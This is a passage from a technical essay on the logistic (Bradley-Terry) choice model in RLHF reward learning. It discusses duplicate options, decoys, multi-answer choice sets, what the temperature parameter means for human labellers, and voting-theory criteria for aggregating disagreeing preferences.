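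Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from actual labels to future work. Anyone who attempts it should repeat the calculation with curves other than the logistic. If some curve makes the sums zero, the labellers' choices fit a single set of rewards and the developer only has to change the link. All these curves assume that each answer has one reward and that the gap in reward alone determines the choice, so if no curve makes the sums zero, at least one of those assumptions is false.

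## Similar options, duplicates and decoys

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's choice axiom in his 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener who can choose a Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, which differ only in the conductor. If she likes all three equally, then under the exponential link she chooses each a third of the time, so she chooses Beethoven two thirds of the time. With only one recording of the symphony available, she would choose Beethoven half the time. But if she doesn't care who conducts, the second recording gives her no reason to choose Beethoven more often.

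The formula can even predict that adding a second Beethoven recording reverses her preference between the composers. If she picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 0.6, the strengths are 1.5 for Debussy and 1 for each Beethoven recording. When all three are available, she would then pick Debussy only 43% of the time and Beethoven 57%.

The earlier example of a copied option showed that this objection applies to the choice axiom, independent Gumbel noise, and costly effort with a uniform default. Rational inattention avoids it. Noise shared by the two recordings also avoids it, but only if they share almost all of it. With equal rewards and normal noise, the probability of choosing Debussy is 0.333 when the noise terms are independent, 0.385 when the two Beethoven recordings' noise terms have a correlation of 0.5, and only 0.449 when the correlation is 0.9.

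Perepelitsa notes that Amos Tversky, who took up the example in 1972, attributed it to a similarity effect, in which a new option draws choices mainly from the options it resembles. In Tversky's alternative model, people rule out options one aspect at a time. The listener might first decide she wants Beethoven, which rules out the quartet, and then pick a conductor.

### Paraphrases

Near-copies are much more common among texts than among recordings. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a language model that guesses a person's favourite pet with one of three words, "dog", "cat" or "feline". If half of all people prefer dogs, half should pick "dog", whether or not "feline" is on the list. With equal rewards for all three words, the exponential link predicts that only a third will. They conclude that human preferences for text violate the axiom, because almost any message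 has others that are virtually equivalent to it. They argue from an example rather than measurements, but the argument is hard to dispute for close paraphrases.

However, as with the mixtures of choosers discussed earlier, a population may show the violation even if no individual in it does. Suppose that half the labellers are dog lovers, who give "dog" a reward of 5 and the other two words 0, and half are cat lovers, who give "dog" 0 and the other two words 5. If everybody follows the exponential link with β = 1, "dog" gets 50% of choices from the pair and 49.5% from the three words. Fitting separate rewards to the two groups solves this problem without changing the link, but it doesn't help with Debreu's example, where the listener is one person.

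### Paths around an obstacle

Bobu and colleagues tested Debreu's objection with paths instead of recordings. In the control trial, people saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose between two equally short paths, one to the left and one to the right. The researchers also included a third path, straight through the obstacle, to catch inattentive participants. In the experimental trial, they added two more paths on the right with the same length, colour and number of turns. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three, and showed each person only one version.

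In the control trial, 47.5% took the left path. If each path on the right kept the same odds against the left one, the left path's share should have fallen to 23% in the experimental trial, but it fell only to 41%. A chi-squared test rejected the exponential link's prediction at the 5% level.

The evidence is weaker than that test suggests. Only 37 people saw the experimental version, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%. The test also treats the predicted 23% as exact, although it is estimated from the choices of the 40 people in the control group. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the observed odds are about 1.8 standard errors from the predicted odds (p = 0.08). The result is in the direction Debreu would expect, but the study was too small to settle the matter.

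The paper's own model, called LESS, divides each option's strength by the number of similar options around it:

P(i from S) ∝ exp(r_i) / Σ s(i, j).

Here s(i, j) is the similarity of options i and j, which we can scale to be 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones, and the sum includes i itself. If the two Beethoven recordings have similarity s and all rewards are equal, Debussy's probability is (1 + s)/(3 + s), which rises from one third at s = 0 to 0.43 at s = 0.5 and one half at s = 1. For the grid, Bobu and colleagues treated the three right-hand paths as exact copies, so LESS predicted that the left path's share would stay at 47.5%. The data are compatible with this (p = 0.4). People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

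Similar options also distort what a robot infers from a demonstration. Under the exponential link, a path with many good near-copies has a low probability even if it is exactly what the person wants, so the robot learns too little from seeing it, and it learns too much from a path with few near-copies. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of two models, the exponential link and LESS, and found that inference was more accurate when the robot assumed the model that had produced the demonstrations. LESS therefore helps only to the extent that people discount near-copies.

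They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. An arm can move in too many ways to list, so the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of other movements. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results across samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, and the two models were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the exponential link was more consistent. They think this is because one of the 12 usually has few near-copies and dominates the inference. If so, the exponential link's consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, since that demonstration may be unrepresentative. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the study can't show which model was right.

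### Decoys

In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices from the options it resembles. An inferior new option, or decoy, can instead raise the share of the option that beats it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this attraction effect in 1982. If a cinema sells a small soda for $3 and a large one for $5.10, for example, adding a medium soda for $5 can make the large one look like a bargain.

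The decoy effect contradicts not only the exponential link but every random utility model in which neither the rewards nor the noise depends on which options are offered. In such a model, a person picks the large soda from all three sizes only when its reward plus noise is the highest of the three. Its total then also exceeds that of the small soda, so she would have picked the large from the pair as well. Adding the medium can therefore never make her more likely to buy the large. This holds for any noise distribution and any correlation between the noise terms, so correlated noise, which answers Debreu's objection, cannot explain the decoy effect.

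LESS doesn't predict the attraction effect either. Suppose A and B have rewards of 0 and nothing in common, and we add a decoy with a reward of −2 whose similarity to B is 0.8. LESS divides B's strength by 1.8, so B's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.34 and A's rises to 0.61. In the attraction effect, B's probability would rise. A rationally inattentive chooser can become more likely to pick an option when another is added, as an earlier example showed, but only because the new option makes some information worth having. That explanation seems strained in the case of a medium soda, since its size and price are printed on the menu.

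Researchers disagree about how often decoys work. In 2013, Trueblood and colleagues found the effect when people judged which of several rectangles was largest, so it isn't confined to shopping. A year later, Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported that it appears reliably when numbers describe the options, but mostly fails to appear when people see pictures or try the products. Labellers read the answers they compare, which is closer to trying a product than to reading its specifications. Decoys may therefore matter little in ordinary preference labelling, and more when an interface shows each answer with scores for accuracy and style.

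Changing one's mind after a third option appears can be reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who declines the only apple in a basket, so as not to be greedy, but takes one if there are two, because that leaves one for someone else. Similarly, a labeller may prefer the shorter of two medical answers, then switch to the longer one after reading a third that mentions a dangerous drug interaction, which the longer answer also covers and the shorter one omits. She has learned from the third answer that the shorter one lacks an important warning, so a developer would want to train the reward model on her revised preference.

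This makes menu effects difficult to correct for. Tan and colleagues criticise the exponential link because people make systematic errors, such as those caused by framing and anchoring. But they also see a problem with adding known biases to the model one by one, since the list depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered so far. An algorithm could instead learn the biases along with the rewards, but they cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get the least of what they want. In the medical example, an algorithm that is free to attribute the labeller's second verdict to a decoy could discard the better judgement.

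### Obvious improvements

A related failure occurs with only two options. When one option plainly dominates the other, people rarely choose the worse one, even if the difference is worth very little to them. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers discuss findings of this kind in a 2006 review. The difference premise, however, implies that a small gap in reward always produces nearly even odds.

Suppose correcting a typo adds 0.1 to an answer's reward, and an unrelated answer has the same reward as the uncorrected one. Labellers who see both versions side by side notice the typo and pick the corrected one 95% of the time. The typo hardly matters when they compare either version with the unrelated answer. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry model that best fits the labels if each pair is compared equally often.

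| Choice | Gap in reward | Link's prediction from the gap | Labellers | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected over original | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.950 | 0.798 |
| Corrected over unrelated | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.677 |
| Unrelated over original | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.652 |

The fitted model rates the unrelated answer 0.63 above the original, although labellers are indifferent between them. The original gets a low score because it lost so many comparisons with its corrected version. Similar distortions are likely when developers build comparisons by making small edits to an answer.

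No single curve can fit both rows, because the same gap of 0.1 goes with a probability of 0.95 in one row and 0.525 in the next. Kallus's methods learn the curve from the data, but they would fail too because they assume the same curve for all pairs. Correlated noise explains the pattern. A labeller's impressions of two nearly identical answers rise and fall together, so the fluctuations cancel and the choice depends on the typo.

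### Choosing from several answers

Some systems ask people to choose from more than two answers. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer service agent, who sends one, and that choice becomes training data. They show that the exponential link can reverse the preferences inferred from such data.

In their simulation, 60% of people like one type of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred type they get. The reference policy produces the popular type 80% of the time. With both DPO and a separate reward model, the trained policy almost always produces the popular type if people chose between two answers, but almost always produces the unpopular type if they chose from larger sets.

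To see why, suppose that 60% of people prefer one type of answer and 40% prefer another, and that every set contains two answers of the more popular type and one of the less popular type. The 60% split evenly between their two answers, so each of those gets 30% of choices, while the less popular answer gets 40%. The rewards that reproduce these shares are log(4/3), or 0.29, higher for the less popular answer than for each of the others. If each set contained just one answer of each type, the more popular answer's reward would be 0.41 higher.

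A theorem in the paper gives the general condition for this. It compares the popular type's share of the answers with its share of the votes, counting only sets that contain both types. If all rewards were equal, the exponential link would predict that the two shares match, so the fitted model gives a lower reward to a type whose share of the votes is smaller than its share of the answers. In mixed pairs, each type always supplies half of the answers, so the type with more votes gets the higher reward. In mixed sets of four drawn from the simulation's reference policy, the popular type supplies 66% of the answers but gets 60% of the votes, so it gets the lower reward. With sets of three, the shares are equal and so are the fitted rewards. The more often the reference policy already produces the answers most people like, the more likely training is to favor the other type.

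The complete flip in the policy also depends on how Xu and colleagues weight their objective. The weight on reward grows with the amount of data while the penalty for leaving the reference policy stays the same, so with enough data even a tiny gap in reward determines the policy. If the weight on reward also stayed the same and λ = 1, the sets of three in the example would move the policy only slightly in the wrong direction, lowering the popular type's share from 80% to 75%, whereas pairs would raise it to 86%.

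The same reversal occurred with real language models. The researchers collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and from GPT-4, which gave more information. GPT-4 also acted as the labeller. The researchers prompted it to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one the rest of the time, and it picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many of them were on offer. A reward model trained on 800 pairs matched about 70% of the choices in a test set of new pairs. A reward model trained on 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, matched fewer than half.

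The three informative answers split 70% of the votes, about 23% each, so each looked less popular than the brief answer, which got 30%. The experiment shows, on a model of practical size, that assuming the axiom can do harm when choices violate it. It doesn't show how often people violate the axiom, because the researchers built the split between the two kinds of labeller into their instructions and report results for only one question.

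### When every label is a pair

Most preference training uses pairs, which keeps the problem out of the labels except when one answer is an obvious improvement on the other. With only two answers, near-copies can't split the vote and no third answer can act as a decoy. Xu and colleagues grant that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then optimise a policy in the usual way. But the problem can return when developers combine the labels or use the rewards.

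The problem returns when labellers disagree and a single reward model has to fit comparisons among three or more answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates this with options called R, B and G. When the data contain only R and B, training on human feedback gives R a probability near zero, since a majority prefers B. When G is added, the same procedure gives R almost all the probability.

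Suppose 60% of people rank the options B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. B beats each of the others 60% of the time, but R beats G every time. When each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by total wins, because fitting adjusts each reward until the predicted number of wins matches the actual number. R's average win rate is 70% and B's is 60%, so the model gives R a reward 0.31 higher than B's, even though most people prefer B to R. Adding G has this effect without changing anyone's preference between R and B, and even though labellers only ever see two options at a time.

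The paper's alternative is the maximal lottery, a rule from the theory of voting. It selects a probability distribution over the options such that, if we draw one option from it and one from any other distribution, people are on average at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the simulation, this rule gives B a probability close to 1 with or without G. In other cases, adding an option can still change the relative probabilities of the existing ones. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The rule always picks A when the options are only A and B, but gives all three the same probability when C is added.

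The problem also arises when a method turns rewards directly into a policy. Xu and colleagues analyse inclusive learning, which uses the log-probability of an answer under the policy as its reward, much as in the proposal by Dumoulin and colleagues. The aim is a policy that reflects the spread of tastes, so if 60% of people like one type of answer, the policy should produce it 60% of the time. Fitting the preference pairs makes each popular answer 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If there are ten answers of each type, the popular type gets 60%, as intended. If there are ten popular answers and a hundred unpopular ones, it gets 15/115, or 13%.

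Each label compares two answers, but the policy in effect chooses from all possible answers at once, where each near-copy counts separately. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are many more ways to phrase a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one. They prove that a second method, sequence likelihood calibration, fails in the same way. Ordinary preference training is partly protected because its policy formula multiplies exp(r/λ) by the reference policy's probability. If the reference policy gives the hundred unpopular answers 20% between them, adding paraphrases splits that 20% among more answers without changing the total.

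The problem can return when developers convert larger sets into pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest this as a heuristic for data in which people chose from several answers, but warn that it may have other flaws. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as having beaten each of the others, fails on their example. In sets of two popular answers and one unpopular one, each popular answer beats the unpopular one 30% of the time and loses to it 40% of the time. The odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of the unpopular answer, and the fitted gap is still 0.29.

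Full rankings do better because everybody in the majority ranks both popular answers above the unpopular one. Each popular answer therefore ranks above it 60% of the time, just as in a direct comparison, and extracting every pair from every ranking recovers the correct gap of 0.41. If the developers instead treat each ranking as a series of choices under the exponential link, first from three answers and then from the remaining two, they get the order right but a gap of 0.69. Extracting pairs still assumes that each person ranks any two answers the same way whatever else is on the list. A labeller who reads all the answers together may rank two of them differently because of a third, and the extracted pairs will then contain the effect that comparing two answers at a time was supposed to prevent.

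## What the temperature measures in real choosers

Depending on the justification for the exponential link, the inverse temperature β reflects the unit of reward, the amount of noise, how heavily effort counts against reward, or a value the developer picked. Researchers can infer only the product βr from choices, but they can measure changes in β if the rewards stay the same. Suppose a labeller gets more time and her log-odds of picking A over B rise from 1 to 2. If her rewards haven't changed, β has doubled, so her log-odds of picking B over C should also double.

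### Larger stakes

If β is fixed, multiplying every reward by four has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by four. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), using two-player games in which each player has two options. They compared people's choices with the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, in which each player follows the exponential link and an option's reward is its average payoff given how often the other player picks each option.

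For example, suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins $4 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails, and Bob wins $1 if they choose differently. If both were perfectly rational, Ann would choose heads 50% of the time and Bob 20%, even if all the payoffs were four times as large. Under the exponential link with β = 1 per dollar, Ann chooses heads 72% of the time and Bob 39%. With payoffs four times as large, the figures fall to 65% and 23%.

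The experiment gave little support to predictions of this kind. One possible reason is that β falls as payoffs rise, as it would if people's errors grew in proportion to the money involved, or if they always lost the same amount on average. But the model also assumes that each player correctly anticipates how often the other picks each option, and that assumption may have failed instead. A version that allowed players to differ fitted the data significantly better. The experiment is therefore evidence against one fixed β for everyone at every payoff level, but it doesn't show how β depends on payoffs when a person chooses alone.

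### Paying attention for money

Experiments on attention avoid the complication of a second player. Suppose a person has to say which of two equally likely statements is true, and earns x if she is right. If getting information lowers her payoff by λ times the reduction in entropy, as in Matějka and McKay's model, the log-odds of a correct answer are x/λ. When x/λ is 1, she is right 73.1% of the time, and doubling the payment raises this to 88.1%. If her attention were fixed, the payment would not affect her accuracy.

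*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) reports a laboratory test that confirmed that people adjust their attention in response to monetary incentives in simple cases. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found the same, and an earlier version of the paper reports that the results violate random utility models in which attention is fixed.

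However, Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, found that mistakes depend less on incentives than the entropy model implies. If doubling the payment raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 80%, for instance, an analyst would infer that β had fallen from 1 to 0.69. Dean and Neligh also reject a cost proportional to entropy. The model that best fits their data allows a more flexible response to incentives and allows some situations to be harder to tell apart than others.

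These results support the general idea that people weigh accuracy against effort, but they count against the specific measure of effort that leads to the exponential link. They also suggest that β depends on the comparison as well as the person.

This account is also hard to apply to paid labellers, because a labeller doesn't receive the answer she picks and her reason for making an effort may have little to do with the gap in reward. Suppose her employer pays a bonus whenever she agrees with an expert. She then gains the same amount from being right about any pair. If all pairs are equally hard to judge, the entropy model predicts the same accuracy on all of them, for example 73.1% for A over B, B over C and A over C. The product rule would require 88.1% for the last. Her choices would show which answer is better but not by how much, even though she follows the exponential link perfectly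 with respect to her own pay.

### Evidence, thresholds and time

The drift-diffusion model belongs to the family of evidence-accumulation models mentioned earlier. A simplified version shows why it gives a logistic curve.

Suppose a labeller considers one piece of evidence at a time. Each piece favours A with probability p and B with probability q = 1 − p, independently of the others. She picks whichever answer first gets m pieces ahead. If m = 2, the sequence A, B, A, A leads her to pick A. Swapping the letters gives B, A, B, B, which leads her to pick B. Every sequence that ends with A has a mirror image like this. It contains m more As than Bs, so it is (p/q)^m times as probable as its mirror image. Adding up all the sequences gives

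P(A) / P(B) = (p/q)^m.

If log(p/q) = k(r_A − r_B) for some constant k, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(mk(r_A − r_B)), which is the exponential link with β = mk. A more cautious labeller requires a larger lead m and so has a higher β.

The drift-diffusion model is the limit of very many tiny pieces of evidence. The accumulated evidence then changes continuously, with average rate μ (the drift) and variance σ² per second. The chooser picks A when the total reaches a and B when it reaches −a. The odds of picking A over B are exp(2aμ/σ²), and if μ = c(r_A − r_B), then β = 2ac/σ². So β depends on the chooser's caution (a), the rate at which a gap in reward produces evidence (c), and the noise in that evidence (σ²).

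The average decision time is

(a/μ) tanh(aμ/σ²),

or a²/σ² if the options are equally good. The table uses units in which a threshold of 1 gives β = 1, and it assumes that equal options take 10 seconds at that threshold.

| Threshold | β | P(A over B) | Average time for A and B | Average time for equal options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 2.4 s | 2.5 s |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 9.2 s | 10 s |
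| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 30.5 s | 40 s |

Decision times can separate a chooser's threshold from her drift, which choices alone can't do. Suppose two labellers both pick A over B with probability 0.731, but one takes 9.2 seconds on average and the other 37. If their evidence is equally noisy, the slower labeller has twice the threshold and half the drift, meaning she is more careful but learns less per second. The times don't show why her drift is lower. She may care less about the difference between the answers, or she may read more slowly.

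Milica Milosavljevic and colleagues tested the model in 2010 on real choices between foods, under high and low time pressure. A seven-parameter version fitted both the choices and the decision times well. The researchers traced the effect of time pressure to two of those parameters, the height of the threshold and how much the drift varies from choice to choice.

The change in threshold supports the idea that β measures caution. Variation in the drift complicates that idea, because the choice curve is then not exactly logistic and accuracy no longer approaches 100% as the threshold rises. For example, if the drift varies normally between choices with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it points towards the worse option in 16% of choices. The person then can't pick the better option more than 84% of the time, however high the threshold.

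The effect of a deadline also depends on whether the labeller still chooses when to stop. If someone interrupts her after t seconds, before she has reached any threshold, and she picks whichever option is ahead, her choices follow Thurstone's normal curve. The curve's slope rises with the square root of t, so she needs four times as long to double it. Her choices follow a logistic curve only if she decides for herself when to stop.

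Over longer periods, people also learn which options they like by trying them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model could represent this exploration only if β grew without limit over time. An analyst who fits one β to the whole period would mix early experiments with later, more settled choices.

### Different tasks

Researchers who combine several kinds of feedback often give them all the same β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied whether this matters using three kinds of feedback in a simple grid navigation task: demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, and stopping a robot partway along its route. They estimated β by calibration, asking people to give feedback as if a known reward function were their own.

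In the user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstration controls slippery so that people would find it hard to follow the route they wanted. For each reward function, they estimated β from the other four. Using this estimate instead of β = 1 improved inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people's choices were close to optimal. The same person can therefore need a different β for each task, here because the controls were difficult. The study is too small to give typical values of β.

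Simulations suggested that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming one that is too low. Suppose an agent thinks A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B. A labeller with β = 1 picks A, so there is a 73.1% chance that A is better, but if the agent assumes β = 5, it calculates 99.3%. If producing A gains 1 when the labeller is right and loses 4 when she is wrong, compared with a safe default, the agent produces A, although this loses 0.35 on average.

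But an agent can also do worse by assuming too low a β. If producing A gains 2 when the labeller is right and loses 3 when she is wrong, it gains 0.66 on average. An agent that assumes β = 0.2 puts the chance that she is right at only 55%, so it chooses the default.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that the true reward always remains a best explanation of a perfect chooser's behaviour, however low the assumed β. The proof covers only the numerator of the exponential link, although the denominator also depends on the rewards. If the two candidate sets of rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2, 1 and 3, 0, 0, a perfect chooser picks A under both. At β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.665 under the first set and 0.909 under the second, so the second set explains the choice better even if the first is true. The advice to err towards a low β therefore rests on the simulations and on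 how much harm overconfidence does in a particular task.

The value of β also affects which feedback is worth requesting. When the simulated person was reliable, demonstrations gave the most information, because each one selects a single route from all possible routes. When she was unreliable, comparisons gave more, because a careless demonstration can follow one of many routes that reveal nothing about her goals, whereas the robot can choose two routes whose comparison will be informative.

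Finally, the researchers simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved on the default value for people who were short-sighted or who paid too much attention to the most intense moments. It did not help for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain outcomes, and their best-fitting β varied considerably between reward functions. In such cases, β measures how badly the model fits a particular task, so a value estimated on one task may not apply to the next.

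### Using β to discount biased labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the developers set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where they tune k and θ on a validation set. As the estimated probability of bias rises, β falls towards zero, and the label has less influence on the reward model.

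They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The researchers paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one, and simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained reward models on these labels and used them to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Fine-tuning raised the model's share of unbiased answers from 42.4% to 67.6%, but with β fixed at 1 it lowered the share to 1.8%.

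Other fixed values of β did no better, as expected, because using the same β for every label only changes the unit of reward, and the biased answer still wins most comparisons. Varying β changes the result because β then depends on which answer the labeller chose. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer, the unbiased answer gets the higher fitted reward whenever its label has more than three times the β of each of the others. With a β of 1 for that label and 0.1 for the others, the unbiased answer's reward is 1.64 higher, although it lost three of the four comparisons.

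This β is better thought of as a weight that the developers give to each label, because it no longer describes a chooser. Suppose the unbiased answer's reward is 2 higher. With β = 1 for the label that favours it, the formula gives that label a probability of 0.881. With β = 0.1 for the opposite label, it gives 0.450. The labeller has to pick one of the two answers, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.33.

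The results therefore depend mainly on how well the language model detects bias. It identified the more biased answer in over 85% of cases for 21 kinds of bias, and in each of these the fine-tuned model gave the unbiased answer at least 80 percentage points more often than with a fixed β. For the four kinds where detection was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. Because the researchers simulated the labels, the experiment does not measure human β. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit human feedback risks paternalism. That risk is greatest where questions have no correct answer, because an unusual preference may look like a bias.

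### Careful and careless labellers

So far β has described one person or one label, but developers usually fit a single β to many people. Suppose all labellers give A, B and C rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Half are careful (β = 3) and half are careless (β = 0.3).

| Choice | β = 3 | β = 0.3 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.764 |
| B over C | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.764 |
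| A over C | 0.998 | 0.646 | 0.822 |

Given the first two pooled probabilities, the product rule predicts 0.912 for A over C, well above the actual 0.822. The careful group already picks A over C almost every time, so the larger gap in reward can't raise that group's share of A choices much, and the careless group responds only weakly to the gap. No single β fits the pooled choices, even though everyone has the same rewards and follows the exponential link.

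If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced rewards has β = 0.94, which differs from both groups' values and from their average of 1.65. It predicts 0.718 for the neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 0.867 for A over C, which is too high. An analyst who saw only the pooled data might conclude that individuals don't follow a logistic curve.

Asking labellers the same question twice can reveal fixed tastes. A labeller asked twice about A and B gives the same answer 71% of the time on average, while two labellers picked at random agree 64% of the time.

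### Disagreement about what is better

In that example the labellers agree on the order of the options and differ only in how reliably they choose. When labellers disagree about the order, pairwise labels may not show which labellers prefer which options. Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with the proposition that pairwise preferences can't identify the distribution of preferences among different types of labeller. Identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

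Everyone in two hypothetical populations chooses without error. In the first, half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In the second, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. In both populations, each option wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. But if people choose from all three, nobody in the first population picks B, and nobody in the second picks C.

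This example assumes that the developers don't know which labels come from the same person. Everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C in the first population, but picks C over B in the second. The developers can therefore tell these populations apart without asking anyone for a ranking if they record who gave each label and have the same labellers compare several pairs.

Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everybody treats people's comparisons as noisy estimates of a single shared truth, when their disagreements may come from different values. She proposes judging such methods by conditions from voting theory instead. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody ranks one answer above another, the fitted reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available reward function agrees with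 the majority on every pair, the method returns that function's ranking.

Micha reports that the Bradley-Terry fit can fail both conditions when reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. For a simplified example of the first failure, suppose the only feature is length. Everybody prefers a particular long recipe to a short one, but in most other comparisons people prefer the shorter answer. The fit gives length a negative weight, so it ranks the short recipe higher. A voting rule called leximax Copeland can satisfy both conditions even with this kind of reward.

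When every answer can have its own reward, the rewards rank answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This ranking preserves unanimous preferences but can contradict majority ones. It can put an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others in second place, as it did with B in the earlier example of B, R and G.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that preference training works well in practice, despite such results, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, and one answer wins all its comparisons, the fit ranks that answer first. This holds because each win rate in a pair is then 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate depends only on how many others it beats.

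However, winning every recorded comparison is different from being preferred by a majority of the population. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank the options B, R, G and 40% rank them R, G, B. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36, R wins both of its own with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. A majority prefers B to either rival, yet R is more likely to win both comparisons. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts would in effect average over such draws, which could bring back the Borda count.

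If developers can collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the model. The model then ranks each answer by how many others it beats in majority votes (the Copeland rule). B wins two votes, R one and G none, so B comes first, as it should. When everyone supplies a complete ranking, this procedure satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

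The drawback is that a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. If B always beats R and G, and R always beats G, the Bradley-Terry likelihood also keeps rising as the gaps in reward grow, so there is no finite best fit. The gaps then depend on when training stops or on any penalty for large rewards. The order of the rewards is still meaningful, but their scale doesn't measure how reliably anyone chooses.

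Another possible aim, besides ranking answers, is to match the split in people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, Xiao and colleagues argue that always producing the first ignores the minority. They would have the model produce the answers 60% and 40% of the time. Like the proposal by Dumoulin and colleagues, this makes sense only if the split reflects real tastes and not errors. The softmax of the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards matches the split whenever a single set of rewards fits all the pairwise shares. When no single set fits, the softmax fails a further condition that Xiao and colleagues propose for treating subgroups fairly.
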